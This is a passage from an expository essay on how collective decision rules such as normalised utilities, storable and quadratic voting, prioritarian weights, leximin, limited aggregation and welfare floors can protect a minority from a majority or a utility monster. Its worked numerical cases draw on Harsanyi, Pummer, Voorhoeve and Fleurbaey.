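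Börgers and Choo require this rate to depend only on Ruth's and Sam's own preferences, and to stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. They prove that a person's weight then cannot depend on what that person wants. Anonymity makes all the weights equal.

The first requirement rules out one way of protecting minorities. Börgers and Choo note that a planner might give extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everybody else's, as a form of "minority protection". They offer their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and take no position on whether a planner should choose that way, so anyone who wants to protect the ten with extra weight can reject that requirement.

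Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one premise to Harsanyi's. If only two people disagree about two lotteries, and one person's gain in normalised score equals the other's loss, the collective must be indifferent between the lotteries. They acknowledge that this treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. They follow Robbins, who wrote that the assumption of equal capacity rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

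This principle reverses Edgeworth's, which gave more to people with greater capacities. In Sen's example, the sum rule gave the disabled person only 20 out of an income of 100. If the income can be divided in any way, range normalisation gives the disabled and the healthy person 50 each, because their normalised scores rise with income in the same way. Sen's own axiom would give the disabled person more than half.

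But equal capacity is a poor assumption when one person has more at stake. Suppose a hospital has one dose of morphine and two patients, one with severe burns and one with a headache. Each cares only about getting the dose, so each scores 1 with it and 0 without it. Relative utilitarianism therefore ranks giving it to the burn patient and giving it to the headache patient as equally good.

### Why the ten still lose

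When there are only two options, range normalisation becomes majority voting, because everyone with a preference gives one option 1 and the other 0. In the worked case, H beats Q by 90 to 10, however much H harms the ten. The ten lose for the same reason M does, which is that normalisation ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose.

A third option can help a minority. In Cederborg's 51% case, the option of hurting the 49 (P) beat any compromise in a majority vote. Suppose the 51 give P a score of 1, leaving the minority alone 0, and the compromise 0.9, while the 49 give P 0 and the other two options 1 each. P then scores 51, leaving the minority alone scores 49, and the compromise wins with 94.9.

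A third option can also change the verdict on the first two even if it has no chance of winning. A person's stake in the choice between H and Q is the gap between that person's normalised scores for the two. Adding an option that is dreadful for that person widens their range and so shrinks their stake. The table adds various third options, called Z, to the original worked case, where H gives 11 to each of the ninety and 2 to each of the ten.

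| Third option Z | Combined stake of the ninety in H | Combined stake of the ten in Q | Which of H and Q scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | H |
| The ninety at -89, the ten at 10 | 0.9 | 10 | Q |
| The ninety at 10, the ten at -790 | 90 | 0.1 | H |
| Everyone at -90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | H |

When Z threatens only the ninety, they count for very little in the choice between H and Q, and the ten win. When Z threatens only the ten, each of them has a stake of 0.01 instead of 1. This is worrying because persecuted people often face worse possibilities than anyone else. If massacre is among the options, a confiscatory tax on the minority counts as almost no loss. When everyone's worst option is equally bad, the result is close to that of the sum rule, under which H won by 90 to 80.

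People can also exploit the dependence on third options by lying. If Z would harm the ninety, they can claim that Q would be just as bad for them. Their reported scores are then 1 for H and 0 for Q and Z, so H again wins by 90 to 10. Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that if a normalisation respects unanimous preferences and makes nobody a dictator, it can't be immune to lying or to the influence of irrelevant options.

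### One decision or a whole life

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) distinguish narrow methods, which rescale utilities separately for each decision, from broad methods, which use one scale for all the decisions that might arise. They prefer broad methods, partly because a narrow method can choose A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. Range normalisation can do this when applied narrowly, because it turns each of those decisions into a majority vote, and majority preferences can be cyclic.

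Their more important reason is that a narrow method gives everyone the same stake in every decision. Someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream has a stake of 1, and so does someone choosing between freedom and prison. On a broad scale, the second person's stake can be far larger.

A simple broad scale sets each person's worst possible life at 0 and their best at 1. (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would instead equalise the average range over the sets of options that might arise.) Suppose ordinary lives can run from -100 to 100, and M's can run from -100 to 1,900. The scale then divides an ordinary person's gain or loss by 200, and M's by 2,000.

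| Proposal | Sum rule | Range within the decision | Range over a whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, with the ten at 2 | Approved, 90 to 80 | Approved, 90 to 10 | Approved, 0.45 to 0.40 |
| H, with the ten at -10 | Rejected, 90 to 200 | Approved, 90 to 10 | Rejected, 0.45 to 1.00 |
| M gains 100 and a hundred others lose 0.9 each | Approved, 100 to 90 | Rejected, 1 to 100 | Rejected, 0.05 to 0.45 |
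| A victim loses 100 and a hundred others gain 0.9 each | Rejected, 90 to 100 | Approved, 100 to 1 | Rejected, 0.45 to 0.50 |

Using the lifelong scale, we can reject M's claim and still protect the victim, which we could not do with a fixed limit on gains and losses. M and the victim each have 100 units at stake, but M's possible lives span a much wider range, so 100 units are a smaller share of it.

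Range normalisation disadvantages anyone with an unusually large capacity for suffering. Suppose the possible lives of Chappell's negative utility monster span ten million units of welfare. A year of torture that lowers its welfare by 1,000 units then counts as 0.0001. A week of mild discomfort that lowers an ordinary person's welfare by a tenth of a unit counts as 0.0005, so the ordinary person would get the painkiller. An upper limit on happiness doesn't have this drawback, because it leaves misery at full size, whereas range normalisation scales down both.

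Broad scales are also hard to use, because placing a single outcome requires knowing roughly where it falls among everything that could happen to a person. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit this, but reply that they are looking for a standard of what is right, which need not be a practical procedure.

### Variance normalisation

Equalising the range is only one way to put people on a common scale. Hausman argued that it was the only defensible way to compare the strength of people's preferences, but Sen had pointed out in 1970 that one could just as well set everyone's worst option at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both methods and instead equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean.

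Most of their argument concerns moral theories, because someone who is unsure which theory is true faces the same problem of comparing scales. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

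Range normalisation can create a similar imbalance between people. It favours those who sort every option into acceptable or unacceptable, because they have a full stake in any decision between the two. Someone with more graded preferences, who can also imagine a remote heaven and a remote hell, has only a tiny stake in most ordinary decisions.

The positive argument for variance starts from the idea that everyone should have an equal say. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make this idea precise in two ways, one of them geometrical. A person's utilities for two options can be plotted as a point on a graph, which lies on the diagonal if the person is indifferent. Someone who rates the options 3 and 4 has a point about 0.7 from the diagonal, while someone who rates them -4 and 1 has a point about 3.5 away and would have five times as much influence. To give them an equal say, we move both points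 to the same distance from the diagonal. For any number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

That result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead measured as the largest difference along any one axis, the same argument supports range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that geometry alone does not settle which normalisation to use.

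Their other argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose we add a tiny amount to one person's weight. The chance that this tips the decision from B to A is proportional to the distance between the two options on that person's scale. If it tips the decision, the person gains that same distance. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the distance squared, and the sum over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance. People with equal variances get an equal expected benefit from a little extra influence, judged by their own preferences. If we count only the chance of tipping the decision and ignore how much it matters, the argument supports equalising the average distance between options instead.

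Armstrong, who worked with the three on this problem, was less satisfied. He wrote that the work had failed in a certain sense, because no method was clearly the best.

### Bob and the square root of N

Variance normalisation does not help the ten in the worked case. With two options, everyone's preferred option is scored +1 and the other -1, so H wins, as it does under majority voting. With a very large number of options, variance normalisation can create a new utility monster.

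Cederborg's counterexample concerns a man called Bob, who wants exactly one of N options and is indifferent between all the others. Give his favourite a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 1/N, and the variance is

(1/N) × (1 − 1/N) = (N − 1)/N²

We divide his utilities by the square root of their variance to raise the variance to 1. The gap between his best and worst options becomes N/√(N − 1), which is approximately √N when N is large. For someone who finds half the options good and half bad, the utilities become +1 and -1, a gap of 2.

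With 101 options Bob's gap is 10.1, so he can outvote five such people who all oppose his favourite. With 10²⁰ options the gap is ten billion, and he can outvote about five billion of them. Option counts this large arise quickly when a single decision covers many things, since 67 yes-or-no questions have more than 10²⁰ combinations of answers.

Bob might care very little about his favourite option. His influence comes entirely from the rarity of what he wants. When his variance over N options is set to 1, the gap between his favourite and the rest can be very large because he is indifferent among the rest. The person who likes half the options has the smallest gap that a variance of 1 allows.

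The same arithmetic can protect a minority. Suppose there are 401 options, and H is the only one that harms the ten, who are indifferent among the rest. Each of the ten has a gap of about 20 between Q and H, for a total of about 200. If each of the ninety likes half the options, including H, and dislikes the other half, including Q, their combined gap is 180. Q now scores higher than H, although H won easily when they were the only two options.

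The ten lose this protection when many options would harm them, which is when they need it most. If half of the 401 options harm them, each of their gaps falls to 2 and they lose by 180 to 20. A group therefore has far more influence when only one option would harm it than when hundreds would.

The number of options also depends on how finely we describe them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord deal with this by weighting each option by its prior probability. If an option like Bob's has probability p, his gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is still ten billion when p is 10⁻²⁰. Anyone can therefore gain influence by claiming to want something more specific. Under range normalisation, Bob's gap is 1, like everyone else's, so he gets no extra influence.

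### Storable votes and quadratic voting

These methods all require somebody to know everyone's utilities. A budget of votes only requires people to set priorities, since each vote they use on one issue leaves fewer for the others. In *Storable Votes* (2005), the economist Alessandra Casella proposed a system of this kind that lets voters save votes from one decision and use them on a later one.

Suppose a hundred people face ten issues and each person has ten votes. Ninety of them cast one vote on every issue. The other ten care mostly about the same issue and put all their votes on it. They win it by 100 to 90 and lose the other nine by 90 to 0. A group of nine would have lost that issue too, by 91 to 90.

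Storable votes show which issues matter most to a person but not how much they matter compared with other people's concerns. The ten would win their issue even if it mattered little to them and a great deal to the ninety. The system also limits M's influence, since M would have ten votes on any single issue against a hundred.

In quadratic voting, each additional vote on the same issue takes more credits than the last. A person who casts n votes on an issue spends n² credits, so three votes take nine credits. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl analysed a version in which people pay with money in *Quadratic Voting* (2018), but a version that gives everyone the same number of credits avoids giving the rich more influence.

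Because the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, each additional vote takes more credits than the one before. People therefore do best to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue. If every vote has the same small chance of being decisive, someone who cares three times as much about housing as about parking should cast roughly three times as many votes on housing.

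With ten credits each, the ninety can still cast one vote on every issue. If each of the ten spends all ten credits on the same issue, they get √10 votes each and lose by 90 to about 32. The next table gives the smallest group out of a hundred that can win an issue by spending its whole budget on it while everyone else spreads theirs evenly. Each person has one vote or credit per issue.

| Number of issues | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
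|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 people | 51 people |
| 10 | 10 people | 25 people |
| 100 | 1 person | 10 people |

The more issues there are, the smaller the group that can win one. With a hundred issues, one determined person can defeat everybody else on a single issue under storable votes, while quadratic voting requires ten people.

Quadratic voting with equal budgets is closely related to variance normalisation. Suppose a person's utility for a set of yes-or-no answers is the sum of their stakes in the separate issues. If all combinations of answers are equally likely, the variance of that utility is a quarter of the sum of the squared stakes. Giving everyone the same variance therefore means giving everyone the same sum of squares, which is what an equal budget of credits does when people vote in proportion to their stakes. Bob gains nothing from quadratic voting, because he wants one exact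 combination of answers but has to vote on each issue separately, and he gets no more votes for his credits than anyone else.

### How a majority can respond

The ten won under storable votes because the ninety spread their votes evenly. If the ninety know which issue the ten have chosen, eleven of them can each move one vote to it from another issue. The ninety then win the ten's chosen issue by 101 to 100 and still win the other by 79 to 0. A solid majority that can coordinate therefore needs to move only a few votes to defeat the minority.

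The ninety have 900 votes and need 101 on an issue to be certain of winning it, so they can secure eight of the ten issues but not nine. The ten may still catch the ninety unprepared if they keep their plans secret, but secrecy is of little use if everyone knows what the ten fear most.

Casella, Thomas Palfrey and Raymond Riezman studied a solid majority facing a solid minority in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2008). In their model the minority wins occasionally, mostly when it cares a lot about an issue and the majority cares little, so its victories do little or no harm to the group as a whole. Their laboratory experiments largely matched these predictions. This is encouraging for minorities in ordinary politics, where a majority would rather use its votes on its own priorities, but less so when harming the minority is itself the majority's priority.

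Such a majority can also use the agenda by proposing ten measures against the minority instead of one. These might include closing its schools, taking its land and banning its members from public office. If each of the ninety casts one vote for each measure, the ten can block any one of them by 100 to 90, but the other nine pass unopposed.

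## Giving more weight to those who would lose most

Vote budgets and normalised scores leave out how much the ten stand to lose compared with anyone else. Another family of rules again treats utility as welfare, measured on the common scale that the sum rule needs, but gives more weight to people who are badly off or who face the largest losses.

The ten would benefit either way, but a rule that favours whoever has most at stake also favours M, who is comfortable throughout.

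### Three ways of adding

The priority view is the best known of these rules. Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, quotes Parfit's formula for it: "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". In mathematical terms, as *The welfare diffusion objection to prioritarianism* sets it out, we put each person's welfare through a function f and add up the results:

f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

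The function must be strictly increasing, so that every benefit counts for something, and strictly concave, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before. With the square root, for example, a rise from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41 to the total, while a rise from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05.

The priority view differs from valuing equality. Parfit compared the badly off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to see something good in making the ninety worse off even when nobody gains, whereas someone who holds the priority view sees nothing good in it.

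The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies everyone's utilities together. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ranking outcomes by the Nash product is equivalent to using the priority view with the logarithm as f. In the worked case, moving from Q to H multiplies the product by 1.1 ninety times, which makes it about 5,300 times larger, and divides it by 5 ten times, which makes it about 9.8 million times smaller. Q's product is therefore about 1,800 times larger than H's, so Q ranks higher.

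Measuring the ten in different units doesn't change this result, although it was enough to reverse the result of the sum rule. But the result depends heavily on where zero is set. If everyone were 50 units better off under both options, H would win. The product also fails for lives below zero. If H left each of the ten at -10, their ten negative numbers would multiply to a positive one, and H would beat Q.

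Leximin compares the worst-off person under each option, moves to the second worst off if there is a tie, and so on. It selects Q because the worst-off person has 10 under Q and 2 under H. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that Rawls did not intend leximin, although many writers identify it with his theory. He gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off.

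The drawback of leximin is that it lets a tiny gain to the worst off outweigh large losses to everyone else. Suppose that, starting from H, a policy would undo a little of the harm by raising each of the ten from 2 to 2.01, but would lower each of the ninety from 11 to 2.02. Leximin ranks this outcome above H, although total welfare falls from 1,010 to about 202.

### What it takes to override the ten, and to satisfy M

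We can measure the protection each rule gives by how many people must gain one unit each, from 10 to 11, before the rule lets the ten fall from 10 to 2. We can also measure it by how much M must gain, starting from 10, before the rule lets a hundred others fall from 10 to 9.1.

| Rule | People who must each gain 1 | Gain that M needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 81 | More than 90 |
| Sum of square roots | 114 | More than 304 |
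| Sum of logarithms, or Nash product | 169 | About 125,000 |
| Sum of −e^(−u/10) | 129 | No gain is enough |
| Leximin | No number is enough | No gain is enough |

With square roots, each of the ten loses √10 − √2, or about 1.75, while each beneficiary gains √11 − √10, or about 0.154. It would therefore take a little over 113 beneficiaries to offset the ten's combined loss, which is the figure for square roots. The worked case has only 90 beneficiaries, so every rule in the table except the plain sum selects Q.

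Concavity means others must gain more to outweigh harm to the ten, but it does not forbid that harm. The logarithm rules out pushing anyone to zero, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it still allows people to fall almost that far. If 967 people each gained one unit, the ten could each fall to 0.001.

Going from the sum to logarithms roughly doubles the number of beneficiaries that H needs, but multiplies M's required gain by more than a thousand. This is because all of M's gains fall along a single curve that keeps getting flatter, whereas each new member of a majority starts at 10, where the curve is still fairly steep. Giving priority to the badly off therefore protects strongly against a single utility monster but only weakly against a large majority.

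A bounded function can rule out M altogether. The function −e^(−u/10) rises towards zero as welfare increases but never reaches it. At a welfare of 10 its value is about −0.37, so no benefit to M, however large, can count for more than 0.37, while the hundred others' losses count for about 3.46. But the same function allows H once there are 129 beneficiaries, because each one adds a little and their number has no limit.

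This curve has no lower limit, so it also avoids the problem with a floor on utility. If a victim falls from 10 to -90, about 256,000 people would have to gain 0.9 each to justify the sacrifice, compared with 112 under the sum rule. Unfortunately, the curve gives the same protection to D, whose distress at a private religious practice had the same figures, so D could now stop a religion with a quarter of a million followers.

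### Gambles, and what the function is a function of

The priority view can conflict with a person's own interests even when nobody else is involved. *Three Kinds of Prioritarianism* describes an objection of this kind by Michael Otsuka, Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey. Suppose a patient whose welfare is 10 can have a treatment with a 90% chance of raising it to 11 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 2. The treatment raises their expected welfare to 10.1, so it is worth having. But it lowers the expected square root of their welfare from about 3.16 to 3.13, so a doctor who followed the priority view would not give it.

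In Harsanyi's draw, an official picks the ten losers by lot, so all hundred people face the same gamble. They all prefer it to Q, but the priority view rejects it. A defender of that view must either give up Harsanyi's premise that the collective follows unanimous preference or apply the square root to each person's expected welfare. The second option would respect unanimous preference, but it would approve the draw and leave ten people at 2.

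In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) raises a more basic difficulty, that the priority view is hard to state precisely. To say that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone badly off, we need to know when two benefits are the same size. The square root of welfare on one scale is welfare on another, so unless something fixes the scale, a priority view and a plain sum can be the same formula. Some defenders have fixed it with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent choices between gambles. Greaves argues that this turns the view into a different theory, open to different objections. The thresholds of 114 and 169 are meaningful only to the extent that the welfare scale used to calculate them is.

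### The priority monster

Chappell relied on priority for the badly off to explain why a monster in agony seems to deserve help when Nozick's monster does not. Pummer argues that the same idea implies the possibility of a priority monster, whose slightest relief matters more than an enormous benefit to another sufferer. Most people would rather spare an ordinary sufferer many years of misery than spare such a being a mild headache.

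The curve that dealt best with M, −e^(−u/10), illustrates the danger. Suppose J is at -100 and a priority monster is at -300. Raising the monster by a thousandth of a unit then counts for more than raising 48,000 people like J to zero.

A defender could answer that this function is too steep, but Pummer's argument is meant to apply whatever the function. He imagines Alfred, whose life is not worth living because he is in intense pain every day, and Abby, who is in equally intense pain every day of a much longer life. We can spare Alfred 365 days of pain or spare Abby six minutes less than that. Anyone who gives real priority to the worse off should help Abby. The same reasoning favours giving a slightly smaller benefit to somebody far worse off than Abby, and so on down a series of people. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, a trivial benefit to the last person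 in the series is better than the huge benefit to Alfred.

The series has the same form as Norcross's chain from headaches to a death, and a defender of the priority view has to reject a step. Pummer thinks this will look arbitrary. People accept the priority view because particular comparisons seem right to them, and he argues that we can arrange the series so that every comparison seems just as right. Later steps may look weaker only because we can see where they lead. He suggests also going through the series backwards, to check whether we then doubt the steps at the other end.

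Defenders have several ways out:

- They can accept the conclusion, as leximin requires. Pummer replies that they must then prefer a tiny benefit for the worst-off person to vast benefits for any number of people who are only slightly better off.
- They can use priority only to break ties between equal benefits. This removes the monster, but it also removes the protection for the ten, because H has the larger total and there is no tie to break.
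- They can claim that there is a worst possible life, so that the series must stop. Pummer, like Chappell, denies that suffering has any such limit.
- They can give priority to people who are badly off at the moment instead of over a whole life. A very long life of pain then earns no extra weight for its length. Pummer denies that this blocks the argument.

A limit on the weight itself seems less objectionable. Suppose a benefit can count for at most ten times as much as the same benefit to a person at 10. A thousandth of a unit for the monster then counts for at most a hundredth of a unit. With square roots, a limit of ten affects only people below 0.1, so the ten keep their threshold of 114 beneficiaries. The defender has to accept that, among people in the worst conditions, being even worse off adds no further weight. Pummer can fairly ask why priority should stop increasing there. But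 that is easier to accept than leaving thousands of people in agony for an imperceptible improvement.

### Adding up only comparable claims

Most people think the number of football viewers has no bearing on whether to rescue Scanlon's injured engineer. Of these weights, only leximin's fully captures that view. Limited aggregation is meant to capture it while still allowing addition in other cases. Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, developed the idea in the 1990s with an example in which a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, and saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives.

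Alex Voorhoeve turned the idea into a systematic rule in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). We first measure the strength of each person's claim by how much they would gain from help and how badly off they would be without it. We then discard any claim that is too weak relative to the strongest competing claim. Finally, we add up the remaining claims and satisfy the larger total. Voorhoeve considers a claim too weak if a person facing the smaller harm could not permissibly spare themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one.

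Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest opposing claim and, for simplicity, that a claim's strength is the number of units at stake. In the worked case, the ten each have a claim of 8 and the ninety each have a claim of 1, which is below the cut-off of 2. The ten therefore win, and they would still win if a billion people had claims of 1.

The monster case has the opposite result. M's claim is 100, so the others' claims of 0.9 are irrelevant and M gets everything, no matter how many others there are. Under the sum rule, 112 people losing 0.9 each would outweigh M's claim. Weighting the claims by square roots doesn't help, since M's claim is still about fifty times as strong as anyone else's. To refuse M, a defender has to say that someone who is already comfortable has no serious claim to more, which amounts to a ceiling.

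The rule also gives unstable verdicts. Imagine three groups, only one of which we can help:

- A is one person who would otherwise lose 8.
- B is four people who would otherwise lose 3 each.
- C is thirteen people who would otherwise lose 1 each.

If we can help only A or B, we should help B, because B's claims are relevant and add up to 12. Between B and C, we should help C, whose claims add up to 13. But C's claims of 1 are irrelevant against A's claim of 8, so between A and C we should help A, which makes the three verdicts cyclic.

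When all three groups are present, A's claims make C's irrelevant, and B wins by 12 to 8. So adding A moves our help from C to B, even though A gets nothing either way. Voorhoeve accepts this because he thinks the claims present in a situation determine which others are relevant. His answer at least avoids the situation of Norcross's trolley driver, for whom every choice was wrong.

Adding equal claims to both sides can reverse the result, which is harder to defend. C beats B by 13 to 12. Suppose one more person joins each group, each facing a loss of 8. The small claims in C become irrelevant, and B wins by 20 to 8. B would still win if C's new member faced a loss of 9, even though C would then have gained the stronger claim. Patrick Tomlin pressed objections of this kind in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017). They matter for any large collective decision, because a minority's protection could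 depend on which unrelated claims happen to be under consideration.

### Fleurbaey and Tungodden's theorem

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) proved that no formula meeting a few ordinary conditions can protect the badly off from being outweighed by large numbers of better-off people without giving the badly off absolute priority. They call it the tyranny of aggregation when tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a large sacrifice by the worst off, and the tyranny of non-aggregation when a tiny gain to the worst off can justify substantial sacrifices by any number of others.

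Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, restates the conditions. The ranking must be transitive, though it may leave some pairs of distributions unranked. The other five conditions are, in words:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in one distribution than in another, it is better.
- Pigou-Dalton transfer: moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one does not make things worse, provided the total stays the same and the two do not change places.
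- Replication invariance: the ranking of two distributions stays the same if we replace every person in both with the same number of identical copies.
- Minimal aggregation: for at least one population size, and for any distribution of that size, there is some loss so small and some gain so large that things do not get worse if one person bears the loss and everyone else receives the gain.
- Minimal non-aggregation: there are a poverty line, a higher line for the rich, and two amounts, one larger than the other. Things do not get worse if a worst-off person gains the larger amount, while staying at or below the poverty line, and the best-off people, who are above the higher line, each lose the smaller amount. This holds however many of them there are.

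No ranking satisfies all these conditions. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, shows why with an example in which 100 poor people are at 0 and 400 rich people are at 200. If raising one poor person by 3 is worth a loss of 1 to every rich person, then doing this once for each poor person is an improvement at every step. At the end, the poor are at 3 and the rich are at 100.

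Now suppose that, in a population of five, it is better to have one person at 0 and four at 200 than one at 3 and four at 100, since one person loses 3 and each of the others gains 100. If we replace each person with a hundred copies, we get the two distributions of 500 people from before. By replication invariance the first is still better, but the chain of improvements led from the first to the second.

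This version does not need the Pareto and Pigou-Dalton conditions, because its priority condition covers gains of any size. In the 2010 theorem, the worst off have a guaranteed claim only to a gain of a certain size. The Pigou-Dalton condition then allows the recipient to share that gain among the other poor people, which has the same effect as many small gains.

Every rule must therefore give up at least one condition:

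| View | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Sum rule, and the priority view with finite weights | Minimal non-aggregation |
| Leximin | Minimal aggregation |
| Geometric Gini rule | Replication invariance |
| Pairwise comparison of complaints | Transitivity |

The geometric Gini rule gives a weight of 1 to the best-off position, 2 to the next, then 4, 8 and so on down to the worst off, whose weight is larger than all the others combined. In the worked case, each of the ninety would have to gain more than 8,184 units to justify the ten's losses, and adding more beneficiaries would not lower that figure. But the rule's ranking of two distributions can reverse when every person is duplicated. Fleurbaey and colleagues compare two people at 5 each with one at 3 and one at 10. The unequal pair scores higher, 16 to 15, but with two copies of everybody, the equal distribution scores higher, 75 to 66.

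Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, though they allow that inequality might be more alarming in a large population, where more people suffer from it. Anyone who rejects replication invariance for this reason has to explain why a village and a country with the same proportions of rich and poor should make opposite choices.

Scanlon used pairwise comparison for the injured engineer, favouring the option with the smallest maximum complaint. Rankings made this way can form a circle. Fleurbaey and colleagues give an example with three people, measuring complaints in square roots of welfare. Welfare levels of 1, 1 and 15 beat 1, 0 and 17, which beat 0, 0 and 25, which in turn beat 1, 1 and 15. They consider such circles too serious a drawback to accept.

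Sakamoto shows that it matters how we state the case for aggregation. One version, which lets a fixed number of people who gain a lot outweigh one person's small loss, conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even if we drop both replication invariance and the Pigou-Dalton condition. We can illustrate the steps of the proof with made-up figures. Suppose there are 501 poor people and 20,040 rich ones. A poor person's gain of 3 is worth a loss of 0.01 to every rich person, and a poor person's loss of 1 is worth a gain of 5 to ten rich people.

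First we raise each of the poor by 3 in turn, which takes a total of 5.01 from every rich person. Then each poor person gives up 1 unit four times, each time to benefit a different ten rich people, until every rich person has gained 5. No step makes things worse, yet each poor person ends up losing 1 and each rich person ends up losing 0.01.

The other version requires the people who gain to be a sufficiently large share of the population. Sakamoto finds that this is compatible with minimal non-aggregation, equal treatment and a stronger form of Pareto, as long as we give up replication invariance. Sakamoto also shows that if we protect individuals by requiring every large loss to outweigh sufficiently small gains, with no poverty line to restrict the principle, then leximin is the only rule that also satisfies replication invariance, equal treatment and strong Pareto.

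### Guaranteed floors

Fleurbaey and colleagues also mention the option of weakening minimal aggregation so that it does not cover gains to people who are already well off. Benefits to poor people can then be added up and weighed against each other, but a desperately poor person never has to lose anything for the sake of the super-affluent.

A guaranteed floor works similarly. The rule maximises total or average welfare among the options that leave nobody below the floor. With a floor of 5, it rejects H because H would leave the ten at 2. It would accept a milder version that left them at 5, since they would lose 50 units in total and the ninety would gain 90. M could repeat the trade five times, which would bring the hundred others down to 5.5, but a sixth round would take them below the floor. A floor therefore limits how far a majority or a monster can reduce anyone's welfare, but it doesn't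 prevent losses that leave people at or above it.

A floor creates a problem when someone is below it and nobody can lift them to it, as with the negative utility monster. If the rule requires us to bring everyone as close to the floor as possible, we must give the monster everything the others have above the floor, however little relief this brings. The rule then gives those below the floor a form of absolute priority.

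Income floors are popular with people who have to choose a principle of distribution themselves. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested Rawls's prediction, which Harsanyi disputed, that people who didn't know their place in society would favour the worst off. They asked groups of students to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before anyone knew which income they would get. The groups could choose to maximise the minimum income, the average income, the average above a guaranteed floor, or the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor.

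The groups were able to agree, and by far their most common choice was the highest average with a floor. Angry Bear's blog post *Rawls Part III* (2003) gives second-hand figures for 83 groups. Ten chose the highest average, one chose the highest minimum, and the other 72 (87%) chose a compromise between the two. The post also describes a similar study in India, where students gave up some average income to raise the minimum, though much less than Rawls's principle demands. When three Polish researchers repeated the American experiment, most of their groups also agreed on an average with a floor.

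In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argue that such experiments can settle what Harsanyi and Rawls could not, because each philosopher reasoned alone, from a single point of view. The results count against Rawls's prediction but are weaker evidence about what is fair. The students were dividing income, and an income that keeps one person comfortable may leave a disabled person in misery.

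The students also had a selfish reason to want a floor, since any of them might have ended up with the lowest income. Ninety people who already know they will not be among the ten do not have that reason.

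## Leaving out the wish to harm others

Weights and floors treat a gain the same way whatever its source. But some people want a minority harmed even when they would gain no land, money or comfort from it. Several philosophers have proposed giving such wishes no weight, however many people share them.

An external preference is a preference about what happens to other people rather than about one's own life. A hostile preference is an external preference for someone else to suffer harm or loss. Utility here means strength of preference and includes the pleasure people feel when they get what they want.

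### When the harm is the whole benefit

Suppose all the ninety in the worked case gain from H is pleasure in knowing that the ten are suffering. The figures are the same as before, so the sum rule still picks H by 1,010 to 1,000. If we leave out that pleasure, the total under H falls to 920 and the rule picks Q.

In the original case, the sum rule switched to Q once H left each of the ten below 1. That limit disappears if the ninety's pleasure grows with the ten's suffering. Suppose each of the ninety gains one unit for every 80 units that the ten lose between them. Each unit the ten lose then gives the ninety 1.125 units in total, so the sum rule selects the worst harm available.

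| Each of the ten is at | Each of the ninety is at | Total with malice counted | Total with malice left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Q) | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 11 | 1,010 | 920 |
| -10 | 12.5 | 1,025 | 800 |
| -90 | 22.5 | 1,125 | 0 |

If we exclude the wish to harm others, the number of people who have it makes no difference. Under the priority view with logarithms, 169 people who each gained one unit could outweigh the ten, but even a billion people could not if their gains were given no weight.

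To exclude malice, we need to know more than people's utilities. Someone who rises from 10 to 11 by taking land from the ten has the same figures as someone whose gain comes from satisfied spite, so a rule that uses only the figures must treat them alike. Many people also have both motives. If malice accounts for more than a ninth of what each of the ninety gains under H, their other gains total less than 80, and Q wins.

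### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, excludes hostile preferences even though he thinks that what is good for people ultimately depends on what they want. He first corrects people's preferences for mistakes, counting only those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind. But a calm and well-informed person can still be a sadist, so he also excludes all clearly antisocial preferences, listing sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

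Harsanyi argues that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. In his view, malicious people remain members of the moral community, but "not with [their] whole personality", because their hostile feelings have no claim to be counted.

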